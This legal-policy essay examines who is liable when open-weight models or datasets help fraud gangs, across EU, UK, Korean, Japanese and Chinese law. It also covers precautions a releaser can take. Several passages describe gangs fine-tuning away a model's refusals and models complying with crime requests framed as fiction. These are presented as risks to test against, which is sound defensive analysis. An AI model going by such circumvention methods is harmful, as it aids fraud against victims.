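In Germany, the obvious basis for a claim is section 823(2) of the Civil Code, which lets people claim damages when they are harmed by a breach of a statute intended to protect people like them. No court seems to have decided whether the AI Act's duties for models qualify. The duty to keep documentation for regulators almost certainly doesn't. The duty to reduce systemic risks is more likely to qualify, but it is aimed at large-scale harm, and €320,000 lost to a phone gang is far below that scale. In other countries, victims could use a breach of these duties as evidence of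 carelessness.

In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have lightened the claimant's burden of proof and allowed courts to order AI providers to hand over evidence and to presume causation under certain conditions.

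The directive's presumption would have been narrow. If a carelessly trained recruitment system rejected a job applicant, for example, the court could have presumed that the carelessness led to the rejection, provided the applicant proved the carelessness and it was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output. The applicant would still have had to prove that the rejection cost them money.

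The victims of the phone scam have the most trouble with the second link, because they can't show that the gang used anything the model wrote. The directive would not have helped them, because its rules on ordering the disclosure of evidence covered only high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, and not general-purpose models as such. The rejected applicant therefore lost much more from the directive's withdrawal than fraud victims did.

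The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would probably drop its proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal was already in difficulty when US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a Paris summit just before the announcement. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), which leaves negligence to the 27 member states' national laws.

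### Britain puts international principles first

Britain has no general AI statute, so existing criminal and negligence law applies to those who release datasets or AI models there. That law doesn't settle whether a company is acting illegally if it expects a few of its millions of users to commit fraud.

In Britain, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, Business Quarter reported in December. On 30 November he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A fraud victim could not sue a company under a declaration of principles, even if other governments sign it.

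### South Korea's AI Basic Act and misuse by strangers

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the Act applies to only three areas: high-impact AI, the safety of high-performance AI, and transparency about generative AI. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the definition of high-impact AI covers uses such as energy supply, medical devices, loan assessments and the grading of schoolchildren. Advising fraudsters is not an essential service, so a model that does it falls outside this definition.

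The Act does not make a developer liable because a stranger misused its model. Its closest provision requires operators of high-performance AI to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to prepare for safety incidents. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and far more than a model needs to be used in a phone scam.

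It is also unclear who has to comply. The Act covers "AI business operators", which IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* defines as any entity engaged in business related to the AI industry. IAPP adds that the text says little about which party in the supply chain owes which duty, and that the ministry's guidelines help but aren't binding. The lab is probably not an operator, because it published judgments and supplied no AI. A university that released a trained model would be more likely to count as one. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) warns that the Korean categories don't match the EU's, so companies can't simply reuse their analysis of EU law.

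Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members of the National Assembly filed nine bills to amend the Act, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the government designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Another would state as a principle that people may use non-personal data to train AI, which would reassure a lab that publishes properly redacted judgments. None of the bills that 안 describes covers compensation for fraud.

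Korean victims would have to rely on general tort law, which can require someone who carelessly helped a wrongdoer to pay damages. In cases where people handed over bank accounts that phone scammers then used, Korea's Supreme Court asks whether those people could have foreseen that use.

### Japan's guidance on careless helpers

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, has no penalties. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* explains that the government can give businesses guidance and advice, and can publicly name those that ignore their obligations.

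Japan's government now wants stronger powers. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill that would oblige providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), an earlier outline, from 18 November, would penalise providers only for defying government orders or demands for reports, not for how they developed their AI. The outline would also cover foreign services if enough people in Japan use them.

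The November outline would regulate providers of information-processing services that use AI, which arguably excludes a company that only posts model weights for download. Google told the working group that safety standards should apply to every business, whether or not its models are open-weight. The outline sets no performance threshold, so it is not yet clear which models the law would cover.

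Civil liability is more of a threat. In April 2026 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability*, which doesn't bind the courts but collects the relevant judgments. Japanese product liability covers only movable things, so it doesn't apply to software on its own. But under Article 719(2) of the Civil Code, anyone who aids someone else's tort is jointly liable with them, and some courts have held that careless help is enough.

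Two of those judgments concern fraud. In 2016 a Tokyo court ordered people to pay damages because they had sent their identity documents to a supposed employer, who used the documents to open accounts for a fraudulent business. They did not know about the fraud, but they could easily have realised that something illegal was likely. In 2017 the Tokyo High Court held that someone who had leased an office to a fraudulent investment company had negligently aided the fraud.

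METI's main example is a Supreme Court judgment of 2001 about a company that leased karaoke machines to bars. Bars often used such machines without paying for the music, and the company could easily have checked whether a customer had applied for a licence. The court held that it should have done so before delivering the machine. From this and the fraud cases, METI draws two factors to weigh together:

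- how likely the product is to cause an infringement, and how serious the infringement would be;
- how well the supplier could recognise that it was happening.

METI applies them to an image generator that an advertiser deliberately uses to imitate a celebrity. Because such a tool has many lawful uses, METI would not require its developer to vet customers. Warnings and reasonable design measures should normally be enough, though the developer is more likely to be negligent if it changes nothing after a complaint.

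On that reasoning, the company in the invented case would probably win, and the downstream developer would probably lose if the altered model had little use besides fraud. METI's experts did not discuss open-source AI, though, and their reasoning fits it imperfectly because the karaoke company could choose which bars to supply. A company that posts weights has no individual customers to check, and after a complaint it can only stop new downloads.

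Proof would still be difficult because Japanese courts normally require a "high degree of probability" that the careless act caused the loss. In some cases about Minamata disease (mercury poisoning), courts instead awarded damages in proportion to that probability. If the gang would have cheated 30 of the 40 people without the model, each victim would receive a quarter of €8,000 under this method, or €2,000, for a total of €80,000. METI considers the method exceptional, but some of its experts would not rule it out where statistics are the only evidence.

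### China's offence of assisting online crime

Article 287-2 of China's Criminal Law punishes anyone who knows that others are using information networks to commit crimes and gives them technical support, advertising or payment services, if the circumstances are serious. The maximum sentence is three years. Prosecutors use the article very often, mostly against people who lend fraudsters their bank accounts or phone cards.

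Most of the argument is about the word "knows". A 2019 interpretation by China's highest court and its top prosecutors lists facts from which a court may infer knowledge, unless other evidence contradicts this. They include carrying on after a regulator's warning, failing to deal with reports of crime as the law requires, charging an obviously abnormal price, and supplying programs made specially for crime. The circumstances are serious if, for example, the defendant helped three or more criminals or earned at least 10,000 yuan (about €1,200) from the help. A court can convict the defendant even if the main offenders were never caught, as long as it can confirm that they committed the crime.

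The downstream developer would face serious legal risk under this article, because a model trained to plan scams looks like a program made specially for crime. The company's general awareness of misuse is much weaker evidence unless it has been warned, since every fact on the list is more specific. In China, leaving a file online after the police have complained could prove knowledge, although it is usually not enough to make an American company an accomplice.

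China has no general AI statute. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service. They were written with chatbots in mind, and it is unclear what they require of a company that only publishes model weights. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Until the text of those rules is available, anyone who releases a model can't tell whether "the whole life cycle" includes copies that others have altered.

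### A Korean dataset, a Chinese model and German victims

In a cross-border version of the invented case, the lab is in South Korea, the company is in China and the gang is in a third country. All 40 victims live in Germany and paid from German bank accounts.

Chinese model weights are cheap, capable and easy to adapt, so businesses all over the world build on them, and criminals can download the same files. Kim and colleagues also used a Chinese model, training Alibaba's Qwen2 on Korean judgments. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees complained in a report that American companies were building on Chinese models too, naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

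German prosecutors could treat the fraud as a crime committed in Germany, because the victims lost their money there. German law would then also apply to anyone who helped from abroad. But China does not extradite its own citizens, so prosecuting the company's staff would depend on the Chinese authorities.

To bring a civil claim, the victims first need a court with jurisdiction. EU rules mostly leave jurisdiction to national law when the defendant is outside the EU. Under section 32 of Germany's Code of Civil Procedure, a court can hear a tort claim if either the wrongful act or its harmful result took place in its district. The money left German accounts, so a German court could probably hear a claim that the company had taken part in the fraud. The victims could also sue in China, where the company is based.

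Next, the German court must choose which country's law to apply. The EU's Rome II Regulation generally selects the law of the country where the damage occurs, wherever the defendant acted. For lost money, the location of the bank account usually matters most, though the Court of Justice has been wary of relying on the account alone. Here all the factors point to German law. The German court may still consider the safety rules that applied in China when the company released the model, but it doesn't have to treat compliance with them as a defence.

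A separate rule for product liability claims favours the law of the victim's home country if the product was marketed there, unless the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen that. It is unsettled whether a free download available everywhere is "marketed" in Germany, but this matters little here because product liability would not compensate the victims for lost money.

German law makes it hard for the victims to recover their money. Section 823(1) of the Civil Code, the basic rule on negligence, protects life, health, freedom, property and similar rights, but not money lost through a bank transfer. The victims would need to rely on a protective statute or prove intent. Section 826 covers intentional harm caused in a way that offends good morals, and foreseeing and accepting the harm can count as intent. A claim under Section 826 could succeed against a downstream developer who built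 a scam model, but intent would be very hard to prove against a company that released an ordinary one.

If the 40 victims had lived in Japan, the same company would face a different risk. METI explains that a Japanese court can hear a claim if the harm occurred in Japan and this was foreseeable, and that Japanese law would normally apply. The victims could then rely on the judgments about careless helpers. The company cannot choose which country's law will apply when it publishes a file, because that depends on where the gang finds its victims.

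Moving the lab to Korea also changes which data protection law applies. The GDPR applies to an organisation outside the EU only if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. A Korean lab that publishes Korean court judgments normally does neither, so if it left phone numbers in them, Korean law would govern its obligations.

### Collecting the money

A German judgment is enforceable throughout the EU. If the Chinese company sells a hosted version of its model to European customers, the victims could seize its bank balance in Frankfurt or the payments that a French customer owes it. If the company has no assets in the EU, they must ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment.

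Chinese courts enforce foreign judgments only under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, and China has no such treaty with Germany. Since 2022, guidance from China's Supreme People's Court has made reciprocity easier to establish. But German law also requires reciprocity to recognise a Chinese judgment, and German courts have disagreed about whether it exists, so a victim would have to pay lawyers in both countries to find out whether a judgment from one can be enforced in the other.

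The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, which applies in the EU, would not solve the problem even if China joined it. Its ground for tort judgments covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and applies only when the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country that gave the judgment. The victims lost only money, and the company released its model in China.

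The table shows whom the victims could realistically pursue under German law.

| Defendant in the invented case | Strength of the claim | Chance of collecting |
|---|---|---|
| Gang, in a third country | Very strong | Poor, unless the police there find the gang and its money |
| Downstream developer, address unknown | Strong if the model was built for scams | None until somebody identifies them |
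| Company, in China | Weak | Good if it has assets in the EU, otherwise doubtful |
| Lab, in South Korea | Almost none | Reasonable, since Korean courts can enforce foreign judgments that meet set conditions |

Suing in China would avoid the problem of recognition. A Chinese court could apply either Chinese or German law, because China's rules apply the law of the place where the tort occurred, and its courts accept both the place of the act and the place of the harm as that place. The victims would need Chinese lawyers, translations and notarised evidence, which could easily cost one person more than €8,000. Suing together might be worthwhile for all 40, but only if they had good evidence that the company knew about this gang.

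## What a releaser can do before and after publication

Most claims against the lab and the company in the invented case depend on what they knew when they published and which precautions they didn't take. They can influence both until the day of release. Before publishing, a careful releaser therefore describes the likely misuse, estimates how much the release would help criminals, chooses a form of release, records its reasons, sets terms and decides who will handle reports of abuse.

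### Describing the misuse and estimating the uplift

A releaser can describe its model's risks by naming specific crimes, victims and methods. For example, it could write that a gang could remove the model's refusals and have it pose as a bank employee on the phone. In a negligence claim, that description would show which risks the releaser foresaw. A general warning that the model "may generate harmful content" is quicker to write but gives a court almost no information.

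The description should also distinguish criminals from careless users, as Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* recommends. A warning may stop a clinic from using a model for diagnosis, but it won't stop a gang from using one to commit crimes.

Tse and colleagues recommend two tests for uplift in their 2026 framework for open-weight models. In the worst-case test, the developer alters the model as a capable attacker would and measures what the altered version can do. In the baseline test, the developer compares the model with tools people already have, including hosted models. The developer needs both tests because an altered model can look alarming and still offer nothing beyond what a web search provides.

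The cheapest way to estimate uplift is to spend a day with a fraud investigator and a search engine. Having experts rate the altered model's answers costs more. An experiment in which some people get the model and others only the internet costs the most, but comes closest to measuring uplift. Any of these methods produces evidence on causation and helps a court decide whether further precautions were worth their cost.

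The worst-case test matters because safeguards hold up poorly when someone modifies a model. Tse and colleagues report that a little further training can undo a model's safety training. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have broken even methods designed to resist this, and the more resistant methods tend to make the model worse at other things. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, at least for whole technical fields. It works less well for general habits such as refusing harmful requests, and it doesn't stop a model from using a document that somebody gives it. Phone fraud depends mostly on persuasion, so leaving material out would probably do little to prevent it. Refusals and filters still deter casual users, but the company should assume in its assessment that a gang will remove them.

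Few developers seem to test for this. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. A company that skipped the test could argue that it followed normal practice, but that isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although carrying them was not yet standard. The test may also become a legal duty, since Williams and colleagues expect governments will need to require original developers to reduce the risks of later modification.

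### Choosing a form of release

| Form | What outsiders get | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | The file, at once, for anyone | Widest benefit, and outsiders can check the releaser's claims | No control afterwards |
| Staged release | Testing by selected partners, then wider access, then the file | The releaser can find problems while it can still stop | Usually ends in full release |
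| Access on application | The file, for people the releaser has checked | Research continues, and the releaser knows who has a copy | Shuts out some honest users, and copies may leak |
| Withholding | A paper and results, perhaps code or a hosted service | Little risk from misuse of the file | Loses most benefits of openness |

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose making a model's openness depend on its demonstrated safety. Most models could stay open. A model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value would go only to credentialed researchers, much as the UK Biobank shares health data. Other people could work with the model in a sandbox without receiving its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

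Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can fully release a green model, whose risk stays acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, but should restrict or stage the release of a yellow model and suspend the release of a red one. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, staged the release of its model GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then broadened access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

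Neither proposal gives a developer a number to check its model against, and both concentrate on the most capable models. Tse and colleagues recommend only light measures for models well below the frontier, but such a model may be good enough for a phone scam. A developer could therefore follow the framework and do very little about fraud. But the framework warns that small increases in risk can add up over several releases, so a developer that keeps arguing that its latest model adds little to what is already available has a weaker case each time.

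Full release after both tests is usually reasonable for a model with many free equivalents, because a gang would otherwise download another one. Staged release is better for the first model that can do something new. How a company releases a model is mainly relevant to whether it took reasonable care, and in Britain a prosecutor may also consider whether a supplier of hacking tools vetted the recipients.

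Controls burden honest people. A doctoral student at a small university or an independent security researcher may have an excellent reason to examine a model but weak credentials. Publishing the criteria and letting rejected applicants appeal to somebody outside the project would help, but both take staff time. Özcan and colleagues admit that access schemes need continuing investment, and Partnership on AI warns that weights can leak even from a small group.

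*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting only open weights is misdirected, because customers can fine-tune many closed models too. This is a weak argument for releasing everything, since a company that hosts its model can still close a customer's account.

### Records that may end up in court

The releaser needs a short, dated record of each decision that covers what it found, which precautions it considered, why it made the decision and who approved it. The record should also state any business reason for the release, because that affects whether the EU's product liability rules apply. A company prosecuted under Britain's Serious Crime Act would have to prove that it acted reasonably, which is hard from memory several years later.

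The same record can also be used against the releaser. A memo predicting that "some users will commit fraud with this" records something close to the belief that some British offences require.

Writing nothing down wouldn't help the company in the invented case much, because the whole industry knows that people remove refusals, and employees can testify about what they discussed. The company would also lose its best evidence of care. Sending everything through lawyers has limits too. Legal privilege generally protects a request for legal advice and the answer, but copying a lawyer into an email doesn't make a test result confidential.

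The most damaging document is one showing that the company knew of an inexpensive precaution and did not follow up. If an engineer writes that the model's refusals are easy to remove, the record should also show what the company did next and why it accepted the remaining risk. If nobody can give a convincing account of both, the company should postpone the release.

### What a licence can do

A licence is the releaser's permission to copy, use and change a file, usually on conditions. A use restriction forbids certain purposes, such as fraud. If a user ignores it, they may lose the permission and the releaser may sue them. A disclaimer limits what the user can claim from the releaser. If a bank builds a customer service on the releaser's free model and loses money because of a fault, the disclaimer may defeat the bank's claim.

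A disclaimer doesn't remove any of the 40 victims' rights, because two parties to a contract can't waive a third person's rights. Disclaimers usually cover only claims by the user. For example, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a licence under which no contributor is "liable to You", where "You" means whoever uses the permissions. Some licences also require the user to reimburse the releaser if somebody else sues, which could help if the user is a bank but not if it is an anonymous gang.

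Use restrictions are hard to enforce even against the people they address. Chae and colleagues point out that American courts are sceptical of terms that a website links to without asking users to accept them. Copyright may not help either, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. The releaser must also identify the person behind an account before suing them for breaking the terms. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its Llama models, but according to Özcan and colleagues, people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

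Restrictions also get lost as models pass from one developer to the next. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.1 million model repositories on Hugging Face. Among modified versions of models that carried ethical restrictions, the share still showing the restrictions halved about every 1.31 rounds of modification, so about 35% would still show them after two rounds. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in 35.5% of the cases where a model went into an application, the application's developers dropped the restrictive terms by using a more permissive licence. A missing notice doesn't necessarily free later users from the restriction, but the releaser will struggle to prove that those users knew about it.

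*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes tools for checking compliance with behavioral-use clauses as "severely lacking". It adds that courts have not tested these clauses, and that academic and small releasers may struggle most to learn how people use their work.

A releaser has four main choices:

- **A permissive licence without use restrictions.** It is simple and familiar, and it gives the releaser the best claim to the EU's exemption for open-source software. It does nothing to show that the releaser opposed criminal use.
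- **A permissive licence with separate guidance.** Microsoft does this with its Phi models. The guidance shows what the releaser wanted but probably binds nobody.
- **Use restrictions that people must accept before downloading.** These can bind users whom the releaser can identify, and they give a host a reason to remove an offending copy. They may also endanger the EU exemption.
- **A contract with each approved applicant.** This is the strongest option and the most work. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises anyone who needs compliance to back up a restrictive licence with contract terms or controlled access.

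Even a restriction that the releaser can't enforce is still evidence of intent, as in the Winny case.

### Safety cards and use policies

A model card is the page that describes a model to people who might download it. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026.

| What they looked for | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 99.6% |
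| A stated licence | 85.0% |
| Safety information | 75.2% |
| A permissive open-source licence | 61.4% |
| A use policy in the card or licence | 21.2% |

The safety figure is probably too high, because it appears to come from a keyword search that included ordinary words such as "availability" and "environment". Popular models were no better documented than the rest. Alibaba's Qwen models made up almost a fifth of the sample. Alibaba has a use policy for them, but the model cards don't mention it, and the permissive licences conflict with it.

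Chae and colleagues would replace this patchwork with documents that refer to one another. A safety card would state which earlier models and data shaped the new model, how the developer trained it to behave safely and how it responded to realistic attempts at misuse. A standard use policy would list forbidden purposes. A licence adapted from Apache 2.0, the most common licence in their sample, would make the policy binding and let the releaser withdraw permission from anyone who seriously violates it.

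The section on misuse would be the most useful part for the company, because the company would have to report specific results there. It would have to write, for example, that the model refused 95% of direct requests for help with a crime but often complied when the user presented the request as fiction. This would help a business choose a model, and it would hurt the company in court if it were false.

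Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers may report selectively and that lawsuits over licences are often impractical. They would rely partly on users to report abuse and on hosts to remove offending models. They offer no evidence that their documents would reduce misuse, and list how to measure this as an open question. A gang that has decided to commit fraud will ignore all three documents, so the proposal would mostly help careful downstream developers and courts trying to establish what a releaser knew.

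### When somebody reports abuse

A release page needs a contact address that somebody reads. *Datasheets for Datasets* lists a contact address among the things dataset creators should settle before distribution, along with who maintains the data and what happens to old versions. University projects are especially likely to neglect the address, because the people who made a dataset often leave when the funding ends.

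A releaser's response to a report of misuse should depend on how specific the report is. If someone sends a link to an altered copy of its model advertised for phone scams, the releaser should ask the host to remove the copy and tell the police. It may have to follow up with the host because, according to Casper and colleagues, sites with huge numbers of models struggle to find and remove those that break their rules. If someone claims only that criminals use its models, the releaser should ask for details and record what it did to check.

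The releaser can correct its own file's documentation, pause downloads, require users to apply for access, or withdraw the file. Withdrawal interrupts honest users' work and leaves existing copies in circulation, but it may reduce use over time. An earlier study found 21 GitHub projects using the face dataset MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four as of December 2022, though its search may have missed some.

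A releaser that withdraws a file should leave a notice in its place. According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), creators often withdraw datasets without explanation, so researchers can't tell whether they may still use their copies. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) cites a suggestion that the notice include the reasons for the withdrawal, a timetable, a way to appeal and the rules for any restricted access later.

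In US federal courts, claimants generally can't use a later precaution, such as withdrawing a model, to prove that the company's earlier conduct was negligent. Leaving the model up after a specific report of misuse is often riskier than withdrawing it, because the company can no longer deny knowing about the misuse.

### The lab's decision in the invented case

The lab wants to let other researchers study how courts punish fraud. It lists two likely misuses: training a model on the judgments to advise fraudsters, and identifying the people in them. Before going further, it checks whether the redaction complies with data protection law.

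To estimate uplift, the lab repeats the Korean experiment on a small scale. It fine-tunes an ordinary open-weight model on the judgments and keeps the fine-tuned model on a computer with no internet connection. Two fraud investigators compare the model's answers with what they can find online in an hour. Suppose they conclude that most of the judgments add nothing, but a few explain in unusual detail how a gang got past a bank's checks.

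The lab's best choice is to publish the collection without the detailed passages, which most research on sentencing doesn't need, and give those passages only to researchers who apply and sign an agreement. The courts have already published everything in the collection, but they published the judgments one at a time, so releasing the full collection would save a downstream developer work. Withholding everything would defeat the purpose of the project.

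The lab adds a term forbidding criminal use, though the term may have little legal force. In Germany, for example, court judgments are not protected by copyright, so the lab could rely only on whatever rights it has in the collection as a whole. The signed agreements have a firmer legal basis. A colleague from outside the project reviews the decision, and the record is two pages long.

Some time later, a police officer phones and says that a gang seems to have used a model trained on the lab's data. The lab should do the following that day:

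1. Take the officer's name and call back on the police force's published number. Fraudsters often pretend to be police officers.
2. Call the university's lawyer before discussing the substance. That lawyer represents the university, so a researcher whom the police suspect personally needs a separate one.
3. Stop any automatic deletion and save the dataset, its web page, the decision record, emails and download logs. Nobody should tidy up the files. Destroying evidence can be a crime even if the release was perfectly lawful.
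4. Ask for a written request that states its legal basis. Download logs and application forms contain personal data, so the lab should hand over what the law requires or allows and no more.
5. Ask how the police connected the model to the dataset. The developer may not have named it, since only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets, according to *Don't Trust the Label*.
6. Ask whether removing anything would alert the suspects. Unless the police object, ask the host to take down the altered model.

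Whether the lab should withdraw its data depends on what it finds. If the redaction missed any phone numbers, the lab should take the file down at once and follow the rules on data breaches. If the gang's model used only the public collection, the lab can reasonably leave the file up, because it found little uplift when it tested that collection. If the model reproduces the detailed passages, the lab should stop sharing them while it investigates. One of the approved researchers may have leaked them, and the police can start by investigating the people who signed the agreements.
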